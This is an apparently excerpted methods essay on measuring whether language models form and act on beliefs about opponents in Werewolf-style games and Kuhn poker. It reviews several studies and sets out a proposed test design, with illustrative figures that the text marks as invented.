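Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used 500 positions from Game Arena's Werewolf games, each from the viewpoint of a player who was not a werewolf. For each position, they asked nine models 16 separate questions about one other player. Three were about how likely that player was to be a werewolf. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last vote of the game.

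They then estimated the model's degree of belief for each position as a single number, and tested whether an estimate based on some answers predicted the others. In Werewolf and two unrelated subjects, predictions for the most capable models put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

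Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins 9 points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above 10%, so it should lead to the same answer as an instruction to vote at 10% or more. Weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the decision was a bet. The strongest models mostly responded to both versions in the same way.

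This is good evidence that a capable model's stated suspicion matches the vote it would cast when it has nothing to hide and no other voters to consider. It doesn't show that the suspicion is correct, since a model that consistently suspected the wrong player could score just as well. The votes were also hypothetical.

A private question may not capture the suspicion behind a particular vote. When Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same position, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which reasoning the model had written beforehand. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of group discussions in which an attacker spreads a false claim, has a related limitation because it asks agents for their private answers between rounds, so it can't establish what an agent believed when it spoke. A tester can reduce both problems by copying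 the conversation after the model has reasoned but before it acts, then asking for its suspicions in the copy.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* reports figures from complete games. In each game, the same DeepSeek model ran all nine players, three of whom were werewolves. The suspicions came from a separate program that tracked the evidence, not from the players.

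| Who saw the program's suspicions | Top suspect was a werewolf | Action targeted the top suspect | Villagers' side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 20.5% |
| Everybody | 68.6% | 20.7% | 39.0% |
| Only the villagers' side | 49.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| Only the werewolves | 89.9% | 9.2% | 31.3% |

The werewolves know one another, so their "top suspect" is usually a teammate, and a werewolf who avoids that target is playing sensibly. This makes the second row look as if players ignored suspicions that were usually right. The third row is more useful. In that row, the top suspect was a werewolf about half the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among the eight other players at the start, and players acted on their suspicion in just over a third of decisions.

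The win rates are harder to interpret. The villagers' side won more often when only the werewolves saw the suspicions than when only the villagers' side did, which is odd if the suspicions help whoever reads them. But the difference is small for 150 games per condition. Repeating the condition in which everybody saw the suspicions, with more games run in parallel, gave a win rate of 30.0% instead of 39.0%. A stronger instruction to follow the suspicions raised agreement only from 25% to 28%, and the villagers' side won slightly less often.

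The witch, who is on the villagers' side, can poison one player during the game. Without the suspicions, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and hit someone on their own side 22 times. With the suspicions, they used it in 11 games and hit their own side 4 times. The numbers are small, but the suspicions, or the caution they encouraged, seem to have affected an irreversible choice.

Suspicion was also informative but often wrong in other tests. In *WOLF*, a benchmark based on Werewolf, suspicion of actual werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor settled at 44% to 46%. *CSP4SDG* (2025) tested role identification in Avalon, a game in which hidden traitors can sabotage group missions. A program that rules out role assignments inconsistent with the evidence did significantly better than language models that read only the dialogue.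 The gap was much smaller in a simpler Mafia dataset. A model given everything the mafia know still made mistakes about the roles, so some of its errors came from losing track of facts rather than misreading people.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) leaves role inference in Avalon to a separate probabilistic model and uses a small language model for conversation. This combination matched or beat much larger reasoning models on win rate and the accuracy of its beliefs. This suggests that inference is a weak step for language models in these games, as it was for GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek.

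### When hiding a suspicion is good play

A message in these games is both evidence for everyone who reads it and a move by its sender. A sample game in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) shows how a truthful message can fail. Diana, the detective, truthfully announces that Bob is the mafioso. Bob replies that a real detective wouldn't reveal herself so soon. Alice, the only other player left, tells Diana that she has taken a huge risk, then tells Bob that his reaction seems defensive. The players vote Diana out, and the mafia win. If Bob and Diana voted for each other, Alice cast the deciding vote against Diana, whom she had just defended.

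A mismatch between what a player says and privately believes is often not a mistake, though Alice's vote looks like one. A seer who has found a werewolf may stay quiet because the werewolves would kill her that night if she spoke up. A werewolf may accuse a teammate who is about to lose the vote anyway, to look trustworthy later. A low rate of agreement between private suspicion and public speech could therefore come from a player with no working model of the others or from one with a very good model. Voting rates in The Chameleon and refusals to lie in Ackerman's ask-tell-pass game are ambiguous in the same way.

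Votes are easier to interpret than speech, but they are strategic too. Suppose seven players vote in turn and a tie eliminates nobody. Three have voted for Quinn, two for Jamie and one for Casey. The last voter thinks Jamie is 60% likely to be a werewolf and Quinn 45%. Voting for Jamie would cause a tie, while voting for Quinn would eliminate Quinn. If eliminating a 45% suspect is better than eliminating nobody, the last voter should choose Quinn, but a tester who expected players to vote for their top suspect would count that as an error.

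*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins if the others vote him out and so tries to look guilty. This makes it risky to vote for the most suspicious player. Across 60 games with three models, the Jester won 60% to 70% of the time and the werewolves never won more than 20%. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. Werewolves know who their teammates are, so they should have asked why someone outside their team wanted to look suspicious. These rates are rough because there were only about ten games per model and setting.

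### Changing the role and keeping the transcript

A tester can separate concealment from a failure to use a belief by holding the conversation fixed and changing only what one player privately knows. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) also holds the conversation fixed, but to study how models treat what players say as evidence. It takes 1,224 accusations from 200 recorded seven-player Werewolf games. Models report how much they suspect the accuser and the accused before reading each message, then how the message changed their view. The models don't vote or speak, so the design measures only how they form beliefs.

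*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) does change the role. It gives six models the same saved conversation from a 12-player Chinese Werewolf game, with the same round and seat. One prompt tells the model that it is an ordinary villager, and the other that it is a werewolf who wants to speak as a villager. Only that sentence differs, so it must be the source of any consistent difference in what the model says.

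The sentence changes more than private knowledge, however. It tells the werewolf to disguise itself, and it doesn't name the other werewolves, so the model has nobody to protect. The outcome is also the wording of a speech and not a vote. A stronger version would take a recorded game in which the last player to speak on the first day hasn't yet said anything, so that any role fits the transcript. The tested model would take that seat in four versions:

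- a villager with no private knowledge
- a werewolf whose partner is Quinn
- a werewolf whose partner is Casey
- a seer who checked Quinn last night and saw a werewolf

In each version, the model speaks and votes in the original game, and the tester uses a copy to ask it how likely each player is to be a werewolf and whom the other players suspect. Suppose the model suspects Quinn when it plays a villager. As a werewolf partnered with Casey, it can join the vote against Quinn, who is innocent in that version. As a werewolf partnered with Quinn, it knows Quinn is a werewolf and usually has reason to steer the vote elsewhere. If it votes for Quinn in both werewolf versions, it probably isn't using what it knows about its partner.

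Comparing the two werewolf versions gives the cleanest test, because their prompts differ only in a name. Comparing a villager with a werewolf also changes the role label, which could alter a model's tone or make it more evasive without any reasoning about the other players. Repeating the test with different names and transcripts would guard against being misled by a model that avoids voting for whoever its prompt mentions.

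The test still needs a measure of whether a change of vote was good. A tester can replay the rest of the game many times for each possible vote, starting from the same point and keeping the same fixed agents in the other seats. The vote that leads to the most team wins is the best response to those agents, and the regret of the model's actual vote is how far its win rate falls below that of the best vote. Concealment that helps the team then counts as good play. With 400 replays per option, the standard error of a difference in win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the method can detect a vote that is much worse than the best one but not one that is slightly worse. The same replays can score a message, although its value depends heavily on how easily the other agents are persuaded.

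## A complete test, worked through in a three-card poker game

In a hidden-role game, a tester has to replay the game many times to estimate how good a vote was. Kuhn poker is small enough that the tester can calculate the value of every move, so it suits a complete test of whether a language model forms a model of its opponent and acts on it. The test described here is a proposed design, and its call rates for tested models are invented examples.

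The opponents are A and B from earlier, who bet equally often. A bets every King, 60% of his Jacks and no Queens, while B bets every King, 10% of his Jacks and half of his Queens. The tested model always sits second, holds the Queen and faces a bet. It should call against A, because calling is worth 0.50 chips more than folding, and fold against B, because calling is worth 0.64 chips less.

*EpiAgent* runs a partial version of this test. It trains a small model to guess its opponent's style in a five-hand version of Kuhn poker, then replaces the guess with a random style or the true one. In one seat, the model's average reward was 0.049 with a random style, 0.181 with its own guess and 0.232 with the true style, so its play depended on the content of the guess. But the opponent was another language model instructed to play in the true style, so its actual bluffing rate was unknown. Programmed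 opponents avoid this problem because their bluffing rates are set in advance.

### Building the records

The tester writes a short program for each opponent and has it play 30 hands from the first seat against a third player, who never bets and calls every bet. Every hand then ends in a showdown, so the record can show both players' cards without breaking the rules.

In each record, the opponent should receive ten Jacks, ten Queens and ten Kings in random order. Opponent A bets with all ten Kings and six Jacks, while Opponent B bets with all ten Kings, one Jack and five Queens. Each record contains 16 bets, so a model that only counts bets can't tell the opponents apart.

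The prompt contains the rules, the fact that the opponent's strategy never changes, and an instruction to win as many chips as possible on average. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that without a stated aim, a model might play conservatively to protect its chips.

### Seven conditions

The rules and the current hand are the same in every condition. Only the information about the opponent changes.

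| Condition | Information about the opponent | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No history | None | The model's habits with a Queen |
| 2. True history | His 30 hands, with all cards shown | Forming and using an opponent model together |
| 3. Histories swapped | A's record under B's name, and the reverse | Whether the model follows the record or the name |
| 4. Cards removed | The 30 hands without cards or winnings | Whether the model relies on the cards |
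| 5. Strategy stated | True history, plus how often he bets each card | Everything after counting the bluffs |
| 6. Correct probability stated | True history, plus the chance that this bet comes from a Jack | The choice between calling and folding |
| 7. Scrambled probability stated | True history, plus the other opponent's probability | Whether the content of the number matters |

Conditions 2, 5 and 6 leave the model progressively fewer steps to do. In condition 2, it has to count the bluffs, work out the chance of a Jack and choose a move. Condition 5 provides the bluff counts, and condition 6 also provides the chance of a Jack, which is 37.5% for A and 9.1% for B. The condition in which play improves shows which step the model was struggling with.

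In condition 4, the tester has to remove the winnings as well as the cards, because a model could tell A and B apart from their totals. Over 30 hands against the third player, A finishes about 4 chips ahead on average and B about 9.

Condition 7 serves the same purpose as the scrambled beliefs that Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4. A model that follows the number will now fold to A and call B. If the model relies on its own reading of the record instead, it will keep playing correctly, and that is also good evidence of an opponent model.

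### How much evidence a record contains

Before concluding that a model missed something, the tester should check that the model had enough evidence to infer it. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested models on a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. Against the program Joshi used as the opponent, even a tracker built for the task couldn't reliably beat a uniform guess about where the role had gone. A model's failure to locate the piece in that game is therefore weak evidence about its ability.

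In the poker test, each hand in the record multiplies the odds that the opponent is A rather than B by some factor. The natural logarithm of that factor is the evidence from that hand, measured in nats.

| Opponent's card and action | How often A does this | Odds for A multiply by | Evidence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, bets | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Queen, checks | 1/3 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Jack, bets | 1/5 | 6 | +1.79 |
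| Jack, checks | 2/15 | 0.44 | −0.81 |

Weighting each row by how often it happens gives an average of 0.48 nats per hand. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3 nats, so a player needs about six hands on average. Identifying B can be quicker, because A never bets a Queen, so a single bet with a Queen identifies B.

Six hands are too few in practice, because with randomly dealt cards only about half of A's six-hand records would reach 20 to 1. The 30-hand record with ten of each card favours A by nearly two million to one.

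This calculation assumes the player knows that the opponent is either A or B. The tested model isn't told this and has to estimate the betting rates. A simple program could do so by counting bets and checks with each card, starting each count at one. It would put the chance of a Jack at 39% after A's record and 15% after B's. Calling is correct when that chance is above 25%, so the program would correctly call against A and fold against B.

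### Asking for the prediction

The tester sends each prompt in three separate runs, asking for only the move in the first, only the probability that the opponent holds the Jack in the second, and the probability and then the move in the third. The scores come from the first two runs. Comparing the moves in the first and third runs shows how much asking for the probability changes play.

Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) used a similar check in *MafiaScope*, questioning players of the game Mafia in copies of their conversations. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them. That difference could easily be chance, but the check could have detected only a large effect, because the 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer wins with the questions to 7 more.

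Joshi instead asked for the belief and the move in one answer, and noted that either method may distort the result. Answers also vary from run to run. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. The tester should therefore ask for each prediction several times and average the answers.

In experiments on people, players who are paid for accurate predictions may also settle on predictable moves to collect the payment, according to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025). One remedy in games where players take turns is to ask the participant what the other player would do after every move the participant could make, not only the one the participant chose.

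### Scoring

The first measure is the accuracy of the predicted card. The King is the more likely card for both opponents, so naming the more likely card would not distinguish them. The tester instead scores the stated probability of a Jack by its squared error from the true value, which is 37.5% for one opponent and 9.1% for the other. Always answering 23%, the best constant forecast, would give an average squared error of 0.020, compared with about 0.002 for the counting program.

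The second measure is the call rate with the Queen, reported separately for each opponent. The gap between the two rates is the main result, and a perfect player has a gap of 100 percentage points.

The third is regret, which follows directly from the call rates:

regret against A = 0.50 × (1 − call rate)

regret against B = 0.64 × call rate

In conditions 3 and 7, the tester should score moves against the opponent whose record appears in the prompt, regardless of the name or number beside it. Regret is not informative in conditions 1 and 4, because the prompt lacks the evidence a player would need to choose correctly.

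### What each pattern of results would mean

Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for A first and B second.

| Verdict | Predicted chance of a Jack | Call rate, true history | Call rate, cards removed | Call rate, correct probability stated | Average regret, true history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent model | 25%, 25% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 0.29 |
| Model formed but not used | 39%, 15% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | either 60%, 60% or 95%, 5% | 0.29 |
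| Can use a stated belief but not form one | 25%, 25% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 95%, 5% | 0.29 |
| Formed and used | 39%, 15% | 95%, 5% | 60%, 60% | 95%, 5% | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium play | any | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33% | 33%, 33% | 0.27 |
| Relies on something other than the cards | any | 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | any | 0.09 |

Regret alone can't distinguish the first three verdicts from equilibrium play. It would also make the last model look good, even though that model must be using a cue the tester forgot to remove. If condition 3 reverses the model's call rates relative to the record, the cue is the opponent's name.

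The second row shows how often the model calls when it is told the correct probability. Call rates of 95% and 5% show that it can act on a belief it is given, while 60% and 60% show that it has trouble with the choice itself.

Equilibrium play is the easiest verdict to reach by mistake, because a model with no particular strategy might also call a third of the time. The tester can give the model other cards and check whether it follows the rest of the equilibrium strategy, such as bluffing with the Jack a third of the time after a check. If it does, and it also predicts both opponents accurately, it would still count as having formed opponent models without using them, because the prompt says the opponents' strategies are fixed and it does not exploit them.

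The tester should write down which pattern of results supports which verdict before running the experiment. Joshi recorded four expectations in advance, each with the result that would refute it, and reported one as untestable because the experiment hadn't collected the data needed to test it.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to be able to tell a call rate of 50% from one of 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

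*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates. The test would need only about 10 decisions per opponent for a model that calls A 80% of the time and B 20%, but nearly 390 to distinguish calling rates of 50% and 60%.

The 93 decisions have to be independent. If the model misreads one record, for example by mistaking the third player's cards for the opponent's, every decision based on that record will be wrong in the same way. If each record supplies ten decisions with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 93 to about 344. Repeating the same prompt 93 times doesn't help either, because it only shows how the model responds to that prompt.

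The simplest solution is to collect one decision per record in each condition. Using 96 records per opponent lets them divide evenly among the four prompt wordings. The seven conditions then need 1,344 decisions, or 4,032 prompts with the three ways of asking. Every condition should reuse the same records, so that differences between conditions don't come from different cards. In his simulations, Ganzfried gave all the algorithms he compared the same random numbers as well as the same cards.

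Decisions in a live match share a history, so the tester treats the whole match as the unit, as Xie and colleagues did. To calculate a confidence interval, the tester draws matches at random with replacement, keeps all the decisions from each, recalculates the gap in call rates, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. In the poker test, the tester resamples whole records in the same way, keeping each record's results from all seven conditions together.

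### How the test can go wrong

A model's preference for one label can distort its call rates. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama favoured moves labelled A in repeated games, so it would appear to call too much if "call" were always option A. This preference can't by itself create a gap between the call rates against the two opponents, but it can hide one by pushing both rates close to 100%. The tester should swap the labels in half of the prompts and report the call rate under each labelling.

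The problem of invalid answers is easy to underestimate. In *EpiAgent*, three agents that used the same 3-billion-parameter model with different prompts made invalid moves in 23%, 48% and 55% of their five-hand matches. The agent that kept written hypotheses about its opponent made them most often, but it had the best score of the three in matches without invalid moves.

Even a few unusable answers can change a model's score. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, 3% of a model's forecasts were missing or unusable, and counting them as completely wrong raised its average squared error from 0.070 to 0.098. Unusable answers also tend to come on the hardest decisions. In Joshi's chess variant, one model's share of usable answers fell from 86% in its first 25 moves to 48% in the next 25. In ordinary chess it fell only to 66%, so keeping track of the hidden piece seems to have added to the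 difficulty.

If the tester treated an invalid answer as a fold, as a poker site might, every invalid answer against B would be scored as correct. The tester should instead count invalid answers as wrong against either opponent, and also report how many there were and the score without them.

A model may also know the published solution to Kuhn poker. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. It did well on famous games, but on unnamed games with random payoffs and two moves per player, the best of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium only 34% of the time. Always choosing the move with the best worst case succeeded 72% of the time.

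The remedy is to rename the cards and change the stakes. With an ante of *a* chips and a bet of *s* chips, where *s* is no larger than *a*, the second player's equilibrium call rate with the middle card is

(2*a* − *s*) / (2*a* + *s*)

At this calling rate, the first player gains nothing by bluffing with the lowest card. The rate is one third in the standard game, but 60% with an ante of two chips and a bet of one. In the changed game, the right moves are still to call against A, where calling is worth 1.25 chips more than folding, and to fold against B, where calling is worth 0.45 chips less. A model that still calls a third of the time is probably repeating the published strategy.

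Some bad moves come from misread cards. This also happens in full-size poker, where Provost and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes completely misread its own cards. *Poker Arena* measures this by checking how often a model correctly names its hand in its written reasoning and how often it mentions cards that aren't in play.

The tester can ask the model, in a separate run, which card it holds and what happens if it calls and the opponent has the Jack. The tester can also add a few decisions with the Jack and the King, since a model that calls with the Jack or folds the King has misunderstood the game. The record should name the holder of every card, because Joshi found that some models needed the prompt to spell out which pieces belonged to the opponent.

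The tester should report the call rates for each of the four wordings separately, because asking for answers in a different format greatly changed some models' play in hide-and-seek. One wording could drop the poker setting, much as Sobotka and colleagues recast their repeated games as financial decisions, with similar results. Another could put the record before the rules. A third could encourage the model to look for weaknesses in the opponent's play, as the prompt in Google's poker event did. If the model tells A from B only with that encouragement, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted.

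Success on fixed records may not carry over to a live match. One model Joshi tested gave usable answers 89% of the time on isolated positions but only 61% during real games. A model that passes the test on fixed records should therefore also play whole matches against both programs. It would then have to remember earlier hands and learn from less evidence, since a fold hides the opponent's card.
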